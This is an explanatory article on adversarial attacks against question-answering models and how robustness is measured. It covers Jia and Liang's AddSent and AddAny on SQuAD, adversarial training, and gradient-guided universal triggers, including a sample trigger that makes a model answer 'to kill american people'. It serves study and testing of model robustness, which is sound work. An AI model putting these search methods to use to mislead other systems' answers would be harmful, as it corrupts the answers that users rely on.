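# Scalable adversarial text generation and the robustness testing of question-answering models

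## What scalable means for adversarial text, and how question-answering systems are tested

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. An adversarial text attack changes the system's input so that it answers wrongly, although a person would still answer correctly. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. They first studied such examples in image recognition, where changes too small to see could make a classifier mislabel a picture, and from 2017 they turned to systems that read text. One motive is security, and another is measurement. A system can do well on ordinary test questions by using a shortcut, such as picking a phrase of the right type near words from the question, and an adversarial example can expose this.

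Writing adversarial examples by hand is slow, so much of the research concerns programs that generate them in bulk. A program can easily produce a million altered questions, but it is much harder to ensure that the recorded answers are still right without having someone read each question.

### Questions, answers and scores

Many tests of question answering supply a passage along with the question. A widely used example is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains 107,785 questions. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) built it by taking paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paying crowdworkers, who do small tasks through an online marketplace, to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. Every answer is a span, an unbroken run of words from the paragraph, so a program can grade a system's answer by comparing it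 with the recorded one.

Two scores are usual. Exact match gives 1 if the system's answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision $P$, the share of the system's words that occur in the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference's words that occur in the system's answer:

$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference is "monsoon trough" and the system answers "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match and F1 both ignore punctuation and articles, so the answer counts as four words. Two of the four occur in the reference ($P = 0.5$) and both reference words occur in the answer ($R = 1$). F1 is therefore about 0.67, while exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the grading program keeps the best score, and then averages over all questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues used this example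 to explain why people scored 86.8% on F1 against other people's answers but only 77.0% on exact match. Most of the mismatches were inessential words such as "movement of".

Other tests supply no passage, so the system has to answer from what it learned in training. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) used one such set, SimpleQA Verified, which consists of short factual questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, got 50.0% of their sample right. A correct free answer can be worded in many ways, so word overlap is a poor way to grade it. They therefore used a judge model, a language model that decides whether an answer is right or wrong. Their four question sets and eight models produced more than half a million answers, too many for them to read.

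### An adversary as a function

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, put the adversarial version of the test into a simple form. An example consists of a passage $p$, a question $q$ and a recorded answer $a$. Write $f$ for the model, $D$ for the set of test examples, and $v$ for the score (they use F1) that the model's answer earns on one example. Standard accuracy is the average score:

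$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big((p,q,a),f\big)$$

An adversary $A$ is a function that takes an example, and optionally the model too, and returns a new example $(p',q',a')$. Adversarial accuracy is the average score on what the adversary returns:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),f\big)$$

One of their examples has a passage about Nikola Tesla, who left for Prague in January 1880, and the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" The adversary leaves the question unchanged and appends a distracting sentence to the passage: "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." The answer is still Prague. A model that now returns "Chicago" scores 0 on this example under the second formula, whatever it scored under the first.

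The formulas alone would let an adversary cheat by blanking out the passage or recording "Chicago" as the correct answer to the original question. Every model would then score close to zero. Jia and Liang therefore require the new example to be valid, meaning that a person would judge $a'$ the correct answer to $q'$ given $p'$. They also require it to be close to the original, in a sense they leave unspecified. Otherwise the adversary could substitute a harder question on another subject, which would be a legitimate test of something but would reveal little about how well the model's original success holds up.

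Closeness is much easier to compute than validity. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, collect the usual measures: the number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other, the share of words the texts have in common, and the angle between the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. None of these establishes validity. Changing "Tadakatsu" to "Tesla" and "1881" to "1880" in the distracting sentence leaves the new passage about as close to the original as before, but the passage now supports two answers.

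Many studies report an attack success rate instead of adversarial accuracy. *From text to multimodal* (Yigit and Amasyali, 2024), a survey of attacks on question answering, defines this rate as the share of adversarial examples that produce incorrect answers. The choice of denominator can change the rate considerably. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before an attack and 50 afterwards, with the 20 original errors still wrong, the attack's success rate is 50% under the survey's definition. A study that attacked only the questions the model first answered correctly would report 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

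### Why text is harder than images

An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can shift each one slightly. One early method, the fast gradient sign method, does this in a single step. Let $x$ be the image, $y$ its correct label and $J$ the model's error. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows how the error would respond to a small change in each pixel, and the attack adds

$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

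so that every pixel moves by at most $\epsilon$ in the direction that makes the error grow. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, a person sees the same picture, and the old label is still correct. The size limit takes care of validity, at no cost in human labour.

Text is harder to alter in this way because words are discrete. A model represents "Prague" as a list of numbers, but a slight shift in those numbers usually lands on a point that corresponds to no word, and the nearest real word may name a different city. Small changes to text are also visible, and a spelling checker may undo some of them before they reach the model. Most seriously, a small edit can change what a text means, as deleting one "not" does, whereas changing one pixel does not change which animal a picture shows. Jia and Liang considered paraphrasing the question or passage, the closest analogue of the image attack, but decided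 against it because most edits to a sentence alter its meaning. They instead added a sentence chosen so that it would not contradict the recorded answer.

They also targeted a different weakness from the one image attacks exploit. Image attacks rely on oversensitivity, in which a model reacts to a change that does not matter. The Tesla example relies on overstability, in which a model fails to register a change that does. The added sentence has "Tadakatsu" instead of "Tesla" and 1881 instead of 1880, but a model that matches on "moved", "city" and the general shape of the sentence treats it as an answer to the question. Both labels can describe the same error. If the altered passage is compared with the original, the model is oversensitive because it has reacted to an irrelevant addition. If the added sentence is compared with one that would really answer the question, the model is overstable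 because it has missed the difference. The second comparison is more useful here because it explains why this particular sentence works.

Both weaknesses persist in models from the 2020s. To test oversensitivity, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put about 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) of random pseudo-words, not selected to do harm, in front of each question. They estimated the change in a model's accuracy on each question $i$, written $\Delta_i$, from repeated answers. Gains and losses cancel in the usual summary, the average of $\Delta_i$, so they also computed the average of $|\Delta_i|$ and the mean loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average accuracy changed by 0.2 points, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 15.9 points after a correction for sampling noise. GPT-5.5, the steadiest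 model without reasoning in the comparison, lost 10.0 points on its worst-affected tenth.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) provides evidence on overstability by including questions that no longer have an answer. Four models recognised 92% to 95% of cases where necessary information was missing. When the premise was impossible, the three models accessed through an online interface flagged only 7% to 8% of cases and otherwise calculated a numerical answer. The fourth, phi4-mini, flagged 47%. The strongest reasoner in the group, o4-mini, did no better than gpt-4o-mini, which suggests that more capable models are not necessarily less overstable.

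### Where people do the work

"Automatic" is an imprecise term for attacks on text because human labour can enter at several points. Someone designs the method by writing its rules, its search procedure or the instructions for a language model, which is done once no matter how many examples follow. People may also write or repair each example, and may check all or a sample of the results.

For testing, a method is scalable if the number of examples can grow without a person writing, repairing or checking each one. People can still design the method and check a sample of its output, since 100 examples take the same time to read whether they come from a pool of 1,000 or 1,000,000. AddSent, the main attack in Jia and Liang, is not scalable by this standard because crowdworkers repair and filter the sentences that its rules produce. Their second attack, AddAny, is scalable because a program searches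 for distracting words without human help, and the researchers read only 100 of the resulting failures afterwards.

The definition concerns additional examples and leaves out the labour that went into the data an attack starts from. SQuAD's crowdworkers were asked to spend four minutes on each paragraph, at $9 an hour. For 23,215 paragraphs, that comes to roughly 1,550 hours and $14,000, excluding the collection of additional answers. An attack that alters SQuAD questions reuses this work at no extra cost. In a specialised field, the starting material may not exist or may be very expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, mention a collection of 510 legal contracts labelled by law students and experienced attorneys at an estimated cost of $2 million.

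Using a judge model to check the generated text can make an otherwise unscalable method scalable. Validity then depends on the judge's errors, and the natural way to estimate those is to have people read a sample.

AddAny needs no human work per example, but it can need thousands of queries, where a query is one run of the model under test on one candidate input. Jia and Liang cut their test to 1,000 examples partly for this reason. A scalable method can therefore be too slow to use on a large scale, although computing tends to get cheaper over time, unlike careful human reading.

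The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on what the attacker can see. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and a black-box attack as one with minimal knowledge or none, though the attacker may be able to submit queries. A range of "gray-box" cases lies in between. Research on text mostly uses a looser division, in which a white-box attacker can see the model's internal values, especially the gradients that guide the search towards promising words. A black-box attacker sees only outputs and has to try candidates one after another. AddAny needs the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers, but some systems return only the answer. An attacker without enough access can work on a proxy model, one that is open or cheap to run, and rely on transfer, the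 tendency of examples made against one model to succeed against another.

### What larger numbers buy

The plainest benefit is precision. A measured failure rate is an estimate from a sample of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for its uncertainty: if a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ independent examples fail, the 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

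For a failure rate of 4% and 100 examples, the square root is 0.0196 and the margin is about 3.8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from 0.2% to 7.8%. With 10,000 examples, the margin shrinks to about 0.4 points, and the range to 3.6% to 4.4%. A hundred times as many examples makes the estimate ten times as precise. Sample size also matters when comparing models. If one model fails on 4% of examples and another on 5%, with a separate sample of 100 for each, the margin on the difference is 5.7 points, which is too large to show which model is better. With 10,000 examples each, the margin is just under 0.6 points, smaller than the one-point difference between the models.

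The formula is unreliable for small samples. With no failures in 100 examples, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail, and with three failures the interval extends below zero. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals from 100 examples contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for four failures in 100 runs from about 1.6% to 9.8%. At 10,000 examples, the choice of formula hardly matters.

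Generated examples are also often not independent. Ten thousand variants of 100 passages carry less information than 10,000 separate passages, because a model that has trouble with one passage will tend to fail on many of its variants. Miller found a large effect of this kind on DROP, an ordinary reading comprehension set with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was about three times as large once the calculation allowed for shared passages, so the questions gave roughly the same precision as 1,000 independent ones. Many questions in SQuAD also share a passage. A count of generated examples therefore overstates the size of a test unless the number of distinct original passages is given too.

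Large sets also cover more kinds of question. Places make up 4.4% of the answers in SQuAD's development set, so a random sample of 100 questions would contain four or five with a place as the answer, too few to reveal a weakness specific to them. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 440.

Testers also need to repeat the test on each new model, because ordinary scores are an imperfect substitute. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) evaluated more than 100 SQuAD models on four new sets of human-written questions and on the AddSent examples. Standard F1 accounted for 89% to 99% of the variation between models on the new questions, but for only about 73% under AddSent. Different models may also fail on different questions. In the pseudo-word experiment, the average correlation between any two models' question-by-question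 changes on MMLU-Pro was 0.00. A fixed set of examples collected against last year's model could therefore miss most of the failures in this year's. An attack that runs a new search against each model avoids this problem, provided that nobody has to repair its output each time.

Wrong labels can bias the measured failure rate, and a larger test set doesn't correct this. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 examples have incorrect recorded answers, and that a model answers those 200 correctly but is marked wrong. If it also makes 200 errors on the other 9,800 examples, its measured failure rate is 4%, with a confidence interval from 3.6% to 4.4%. Its true failure rate on the valid examples is 2.0%, well outside that interval. Adding more examples of the same quality would narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

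Human-written questions can also have wrong or ambiguous recorded answers. When Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 SQuAD examples, they disagreed with the crowdworkers' answer, or found no unique answer, in 6.1% of them. Such errors may have little effect on ordinary tests. When Miller and colleagues removed faulty questions and answers from two of their new test sets, average scores rose by 0.86 F1 points on one and fell by 0.09 on the other, and the ranking of models did not change. The errors are more of a concern in adversarial tests, because a search that keeps the examples a model is marked wrong on will tend to keep those whose recorded answers are wrong.

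## AddSent and AddAny: crowdworkers and automated search on SQuAD

The two main attacks in Jia and Liang add text to the end of a SQuAD passage without changing the question or its recorded answer. AddSent adds a grammatical sentence that crowdworkers have corrected. AddAny adds ten words that a program has picked by trial and error, and the result is usually gibberish.

Jia and Liang call their choice to add the sentence at the end of the paragraph somewhat arbitrary. A sentence at the beginning would be where readers expect the topic sentence, and one in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. The choice mattered later, when they tried to train a model to resist the attack.

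### The four steps of AddSent

The paper's running example is the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

In step 1, a program changes the question so that it is about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between words. It replaces names and numbers with a nearby word from GloVe, which represents each word as a list of 100 numbers so that words used in similar contexts are close together. For example, "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If the program finds nothing to change, it returns the original example, because a statement built from the unchanged question would contradict the recorded answer.

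Step 2 supplies a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, based mostly on the labels that language-processing software gives to names and parts of speech, and chose one fake answer for each. For example, if the real answer is a person, the fake answer is "Jeff Dean". The real answer to the ABC question is a proper noun that the software did not recognise as any particular kind of name, so the fake answer is "Central Park".

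Step 3 turns the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 handwritten rules that each match a grammatical pattern. The ABC question has the form "what [noun phrase] [verb phrase]?", which the matching rule converts to "The [noun phrase] of [answer] [verb phrase]". The output is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

That sentence is odd but readable. Others are garbled, because 50 rules do not cover all of English and the parsing software makes mistakes. In step 4, five crowdworkers independently edit each sentence to fix such errors, and three more remove any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the recorded answer. AddSent then runs the model under test on every remaining version and keeps the one that produces the lowest score. If no version remains, the original example goes into the test unchanged.

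Only step 4 needs people for each example.

A variant, AddOneSent, picks one of the approved sentences at random without running the model. Every model is then tested on the same sentence, so AddOneSent helps separate the effect of a distracting sentence from the effect of choosing the worst of several.

### AddAny's search, word by word

AddAny begins with ten words drawn at random from the 1,000 most common in English. Even with that list alone there are $10^{30}$ possible sequences, so the program improves one word at a time. It visits the ten positions in random order. At each one it assembles a set of candidates, made up of 20 random common words and all the words in the question, and tries each candidate while holding the other nine words fixed. It keeps the candidate $x$ that minimises the model's expected score:

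$$\sum_{\hat{a}} P(\hat{a} \mid p + s_x,\, q)\; \mathrm{F1}(\hat{a}, a)$$

Here $s_x$ is the ten-word string with $x$ in the current position, $p+s_x$ is the passage with that string attached, and $P$ is the probability the model assigns to each possible answer $\hat{a}$. The program needs these probabilities to compare candidate words, because changing one word often leaves the model's top answer, and therefore its F1 score, the same but usually shifts the probabilities a little.

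One pass covers all ten positions, and the program makes up to six passes. It stops as soon as the model's top answer shares no words with the recorded answer. If three passes fail, it adds four new random sequences and continues with all of them in parallel.

A second variant, AddCommon, runs the same search but leaves out the question's own words, to test whether a string can distract a model without them.

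### What each attack costs

With five editors per sentence, 1,000 questions require up to 5,000 edits before filtering. If all three filterers read every version, they do up to 15,000 readings. Extending the attack to all 107,785 questions in SQuAD would take about 539,000 edits.

This labour does not have to be repeated for each model, however. Jia and Liang tested sixteen models on the same pool of approved sentences, using at most five queries per question for each model.

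The released data roughly indicate how many edits passed the filter. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for 'Adversarial Examples for SQuAD'* lists 3,560 items for AddSent and 1,787 for AddOneSent, with identifiers that distinguish original questions from edited copies. If both sets include the 1,000 originals, then 2,560 edited versions passed the filter, 787 questions received at least one approved sentence, and the other 213 would have entered the test unaltered.

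AddAny's cost is in queries. Suppose that the question contains ten different words, none of them among the 20 random ones, so that each position has 30 candidates. Suppose also that each candidate costs one query, that the search never succeeds early, and that the first sequence stays in play beside the four new ones after the third pass. The number of queries is then

$$\underbrace{10 \times 30 \times 3}_{\text{one sequence}} + \underbrace{10 \times 30 \times 3 \times 5}_{\text{five sequences}} = 900 + 4{,}500 = 5{,}400$$

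AddAny needs at most $180(20+m)$ queries for a question with $m$ distinct words, so a question with 20 distinct words could need up to 7,200. AddCommon has only 20 candidates per position, so it needs at most 3,600.

AddAny uses up to 5,400 queries per question, or 5.4 million for 1,000 questions, and the search has to start again for every new model. Jia and Liang ran it on only four models, partly because some of the others did not expose their probabilities.

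### How far the scores fell

The sixteen models date from 2016 and 2017 and are long obsolete. Four were single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, two neural networks that Jia and Liang used while developing the attacks. An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained copies of a model. The other twelve played no part in development, so they were a fair test of whether the attack was tailored to those two designs.

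On 1,000 questions, AddSent reduced the mean F1 of the sixteen models from 75.4 to 36.4. The best model, a version of Mnemonic Reader, scored 46.6. AddOneSent, which adds a sentence picked without looking at the model, reduced the mean to 46.6, so it caused roughly three-quarters of the drop that AddSent did. If 213 of the questions were left unaltered and were of average difficulty, the models scored only about 26 on the questions that AddSent changed.

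The four development models let readers compare all the attacks. The last column gives the mean score when an attack targeted one model and a different model answered.

| Attack | Human work per question | Queries per question | Mean F1, targeted model | Mean F1, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | up to 5 edits, then filtering | up to 5 | 31.3 | 36.1 |
| AddOneSent | up to 5 edits, then filtering | 0 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
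| AddAny | none | up to about 5,400 | 6.7 | 51.0 |
| AddCommon | none | up to about 3,600 | 46.1 | not reported |

AddAny is by far the most damaging attack on the model it searches against. Most of that advantage depends on the question's own words, since AddCommon, which uses only common words, is much weaker. AddCommon still lowered the mean score by about 30 points with ten words that were not chosen for any connection with the question.

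The errors fit the overstability explanation. In 96.6% of the cases where AddSent turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model's new answer came from the added sentence. Models did better when the original passage contained a close match to the question. Of the questions the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly under attack, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of the questions the attack caused it to get wrong.

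The ensemble also withstood the attack more often on short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes and 11.8% of its failures. AddSent always changes at least one word, and in a short question that may be the only informative one, so the added sentence may not resemble the question much, whereas a long question keeps most of its words after one change.

### Whether people could still answer

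To test validity, Jia and Liang gave each passage and question to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer. People scored 92.6 F1 on the original examples, 79.5 on AddSent and 89.2 on AddOneSent.

Much of the 13.1-point human drop on AddSent comes from the scoring, which records the worst result over as many as five versions of a question. Suppose that a panel of three people gets 5% of questions wrong through carelessness, regardless of the added sentence. If five panels answer each question and only the worst answer counts, the error rate becomes $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%, even if no added sentence misled anyone. AddOneSent tests people on only one version of each question, so their 3.4-point loss there is the fairer figure. The sixteen models lost 28.8 points on the same test.

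The wrong answers support this reading. Of the wrong answers people gave under AddSent to questions they had originally got right, only 27.3% came from the added sentence.

Jia and Liang also read 100 randomly chosen AddSent examples on which the BiDAF ensemble had failed. One was invalid because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", so the added sentence still answered the question. Step 1 can cause this error because words close together in GloVe can be near-synonyms. Seven other sentences had minor grammatical errors, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters."

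Among 100 failures under AddAny they found no invalid examples, although the search does nothing to prevent contradictions. Gibberish rarely contains a statement that could serve as a second answer. The samples are small, however. By the Wilson formula, one invalid case in 100 is compatible with a true rate between 0.2% and 5.4%, and none in 100 with a rate of up to 3.7%.

The evidence for AddAny is also weaker because Jia and Liang did not test people on it. They argued that the search would need thousands of answers per question. That rules out searching for strings that fool people, but they could still have tested validity directly by showing people the strings that had already fooled a model.

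### Transfer between models

AddSent's examples kept most of their effect on models they were not selected against. When examples selected against one model were given to another, F1 averaged 36.1 across the twelve pairings, compared with 31.3 for the targeted models themselves. The average was also lower than the 43.4 for AddOneSent, which picks its sentence at random, so a sentence that fools one model is more likely than a random one to fool another.

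AddAny's strings were much less effective against models other than the one they targeted. Mean F1 rose from 6.7 on the targeted model to 51.0 on the others, so only about a third of the original drop in score remained. Strings found against the BiDAF ensemble transferred fairly well to the single BiDAF model, which scored 25.0 on them, but strings found against the single Match-LSTM model left the BiDAF ensemble at 60.9.

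AddAny's search therefore exploits peculiarities of one trained network, whereas AddSent's sentences exploit a tendency that the networks shared. AddSent is more useful to a tester who wants one fixed set of examples for many models, but it requires paying crowdworkers. Later researchers tried to avoid this trade-off, either with automatically optimised sentences, as in *T3* (2019), or with fixed triggers that work on many passages.

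### Training on the attack

An obvious defence is to include adversarial examples in the training data. Running either attack on the whole training set would have been impractical, so Jia and Liang used the sentences from steps 1 to 3 without repair or filtering. They trained one BiDAF model on the ordinary data and another on the ordinary data plus these sentences.

The second model scored 70.4 F1 on AddSent, compared with 34.8 for the first, and scored less than a point lower than the first on ordinary questions. It evidently learned something from the unrepaired sentences.

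To find out what the retrained model had learned, Jia and Liang made a modified attack called AddSentMod. It puts the distracting sentence at the start of the passage and uses a different list of fake answers, with "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2 on this version, barely better than the normally trained model's 34.3. They concluded that the retrained model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

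Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, replied that the problem was the uniformity of the training examples. Their method, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distracting sentence at a random point in the passage. It also draws each fake answer at random from all the SQuAD training answers of the same type, so that no single name identifies the sentence as a distractor. They tested it on a stronger successor of BiDAF, then the third-best single model on the SQuAD leaderboard, and made a fifth of the training data adversarial. The table gives F1 scores.

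| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | Sentence placed first | Sentence placed at random | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

In the middle row, the AddSent-trained model fails as it did before. Moving the added sentence from the end to the beginning lowered its score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1. The model had therefore relied more on the sentence's position than on the fake answers. The model trained with AddSentDiverse scored 2.6 points lower on AddSent itself, but it scored 76 or more on every variant.

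Wang and Bansal then varied only the placement of the distracting sentence. A model trained with the sentence always first scored 79.81 when it also came first in testing and 60.22 when it came last. They reasoned that a network reading in both directions can learn a sentence's position counted from either end. If so, training with the distracting sentence always in sixth place should mainly protect the end of the passage, since many SQuAD passages have only about six sentences. As they had predicted, the resulting model did better with the sentence last (77.73) than with it first (64.42).

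Varied examples did not close the gap completely. Standard word vectors place antonyms close together, so a model may have trouble telling "domestic" from "foreign" however many examples it sees. Wang and Bansal marked each word in the question and passage to show whether the other text contained a synonym or antonym of it. With adversarial training, this raised F1 to 78.91 on AddSent and 84.49 on ordinary questions. The markers made little difference when the model was trained only on ordinary data, probably because those data contain few examples where the markers help.

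Most of the remaining errors had little to do with the attack, since in 63.7% of them the model also failed without the added sentence. In another 33.3%, the model took its answer from the added sentence, but some of those sentences were malformed and did answer the question. Such invalid examples therefore make up a noticeable share of the failures of a model scoring close to 80, although they hardly affected a model scoring 35.

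AddSentDiverse removed two clues, but a model can still learn others. Marcus (2024), in *Power in Numbers*, trained ELECTRA-small, a compact language model, on passages with one distracting sentence at the end. The model scored 84.2 F1 on passages of that kind and 34.4 on passages with two distracting sentences at the end. Models trained with four or five distracting sentences scored above 75 F1 with any number from zero to five at the end of the passage. They still scored below 40 when a single distracting sentence came first, which Marcus could not explain.

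Training against overstability can also worsen oversensitivity. In *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019) trained BERT only on examples with altered meaning, taken from AddSent and a set of unanswerable questions. Its F1 on examples reworded with synonyms was 26.4, compared with 73.1 after ordinary training. The unanswerable questions may account for part of this drop, since Zhou and colleagues noticed that most of their models had learned to default to "unanswerable".

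### Later models, and a program in place of the crowdworkers

Language models trained on large amounts of general text soon outperformed the 2017 systems on ordinary SQuAD questions. They also did better under AddSent, but the attack still worked. In *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, Jia (2020) reported that a then state-of-the-art model fell from 92 F1 to 61, a loss of 31 points, compared with a mean loss of 39 for the original sixteen models.

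A more recent result seems to nearly solve the problem. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) used ELECTRA-base, a 110-million-parameter model. With ordinary training, it gave an exact match on 85.5% of SQuAD questions and 68.9% of AddSent examples. After adversarial training and a further method that taught it to distinguish similar names, these figures rose to 90.7% and 89.9%.

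The gap may not have closed. The released AddSent examples all come from SQuAD's development set, with several copies of many questions, so a random split would put the same passages in both training and test data. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh also describe a training mix with 10,570 ordinary SQuAD questions, exactly the size of the development set they tested on. If these are the same questions, the model may have memorised many answers. They also count more than 3,000 AddSent examples in their tables, which suggests that they scored each altered copy separately. The original test is harder because it keeps only the worst result for each question.

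Researchers have also tested much larger models with AddSent and its descendants. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on models with up to 405 billion parameters, included the AddSent data among its adversarial tests and found question-answering scores "substantially lower" than on ordinary sets. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) used whole fake paragraphs on questions that require facts from more than one place, and four such paragraphs reduced GPT-4's F1 from 91.1 to 77.0. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), an adversarial passage lowered a language model's accuracy on the medical question set MedQA from 35.1% to 24.6%. These attacks differ too much for the losses to form a trend, but later models still have the basic weakness that Jia and Liang found.

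Language models can also write the distracting sentences. Marcus wrote a few by hand in the style of AddSent and used them as examples to prompt OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to generate five for every SQuAD question. A program discarded any reply that did not contain exactly five sentences or that included the correct answer. This left 8,992 test questions with 44,960 distracting sentences, none of which had to be edited by hand. Adding one sentence to each passage cut the F1 of ELECTRA-small from 83.9 to about 29.

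The automatic filter was less reliable than the crowdworkers because it compared strings and ignored meaning. Marcus read 100 of the model's errors. In 67, the model had taken its answer from an added sentence about a different subject, as AddSent intends. In another 29, the answer also came from the added sentence, but that sentence had kept some of the question's nouns. One question asked what committees in the Scottish Parliament are, compared to other systems, and the recorded answer is "stronger". The added sentence described these committees as "like elephants in the African savannah". Marcus points out that a reader would dismiss this as absurd. Doing so takes knowledge from outside the passage, though, and on the passage alone the question has two answers. After the crowdworkers' filtering, Jia and Liang had found one sentence in 100 that still answered the question.

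## Universal triggers: one string added to every passage

AddAny needs no crowdworkers, but it must run a new search for every question. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched instead for a single string, called a trigger, that works on all questions of a given type. One of their triggers for "why" questions is "why how because to kill american people". Adding it to a passage about Nikola Tesla's daily walks changed a model's answer to "Why did he walk?" from "exercise" to "to kill american people". The trigger had the same effect on a passage about falling applications to a university.

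### One search for a whole question type

The attacker chooses a wrong answer in advance, called the target, and writes it into the string. The search then looks for surrounding words that make the model choose the target as often as possible. Let $s$ be the string, $\tilde a$ the target, and $T$ the set of passages and questions of one type. The best trigger is the one with the lowest expected loss:

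$$s^{*} = \arg\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{(p,q)\sim T}\Big[L\big(\tilde a,\, f(s+p,\,q)\big)\Big]$$

The loss $L$ is small when the model $f$ gives the target a high probability. SQuAD models predict where an answer starts and ends, so Wallace and colleagues summed the losses for the target's first and last words. Unlike AddAny, this search averages the loss over many questions and looks for a trigger that produces one particular answer.

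Trying every word in every position would take far too many runs of the model. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) had introduced a shortcut for attacks that change single characters. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient of the loss, which can be used to estimate the effect of every possible swap at once. But the method treats each text separately and, as *White-to-Black* (2019) points out, uses nothing from one example to attack the next.

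Wallace and colleagues applied the shortcut to whole words and averaged the gradient over a batch of examples. Let $e_i$ be the list of numbers that represents the current word in position $i$, and $V$ the set of such lists for the whole vocabulary. The best replacement, by this estimate, is

$$\arg\min_{e' \in V}\; (e' - e_i)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_i} L$$

Suppose each word is represented by just two numbers, "the" is $(1,0)$, and the average gradient at its position is $(2,-1)$. If "because" is $(0,1)$, replacing "the" with it is a move of $(-1,1)$. The product of this move and the gradient is $-3$, so the loss is predicted to fall by 3. If "city" is $(2,0)$, the same calculation gives $+2$, so the loss is predicted to rise by 2. These estimates assume the loss changes in a straight line between the two words, which is often untrue over such a large jump. The program therefore uses them only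 to choose a shortlist of words, then runs the model on those words.

The search for a "why" trigger starts with "the" repeated six times, followed by the four-word target, which stays fixed. In each round, the program places the string in front of every passage in a batch of "why" questions and computes the average gradient at each of the six positions. It uses the gradients to rank the vocabulary for each position and keeps the 20 most promising words. It then tries the 20 candidates for the leftmost position, measures the actual loss on the batch, and keeps the five best strings. At the next position, it tries that position's 20 candidates in each of the five strings and keeps the best five of the 100 results. After the sixth position, the best string goes into the next round with a new batch.

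Beam search, which tracks several candidate strings at once, considerably improved the SQuAD triggers but made little difference in attacks on text classifiers. Searches from different random starting points ended with similar losses, so each task has many effective triggers.

A round with six free positions tests 20 + 5 × 100 = 520 strings. With a batch of 32 questions and ten rounds, the search takes about 166,000 runs of the model, as many as AddAny can use on 31 questions. The total does not grow when the trigger is applied to more questions.

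### Success rates on SQuAD

Wallace and colleagues attacked a BiDAF model, which they described as intentionally simple. They searched for triggers on 2,000 questions held out from the SQuAD training data and tested them on the development set. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's answer exactly matched the target. They calculated the success rate over all questions of the given type, including those the model had answered incorrectly without a trigger.

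They also tested the triggers on three models not used in the search. One is QANet, which has a different architecture from BiDAF. The other two are versions of BiDAF. One uses ELMo word representations, which vary with context, and the other also reads words character by character. The table gives success rates in percent for triggers found on a single BiDAF model.

| Question | Number | Target | Target alone, BiDAF | Trigger, BiDAF | QANet | ELMo | Character-based |
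|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | to kill american people | 0.6 | 31.6 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 |
| Who | 1,109 | donald trump | 13.8 | 48.3 | 21.9 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| When | 713 | january 2014 | 28.6 | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| Where | 478 | new york | 16.9 | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |

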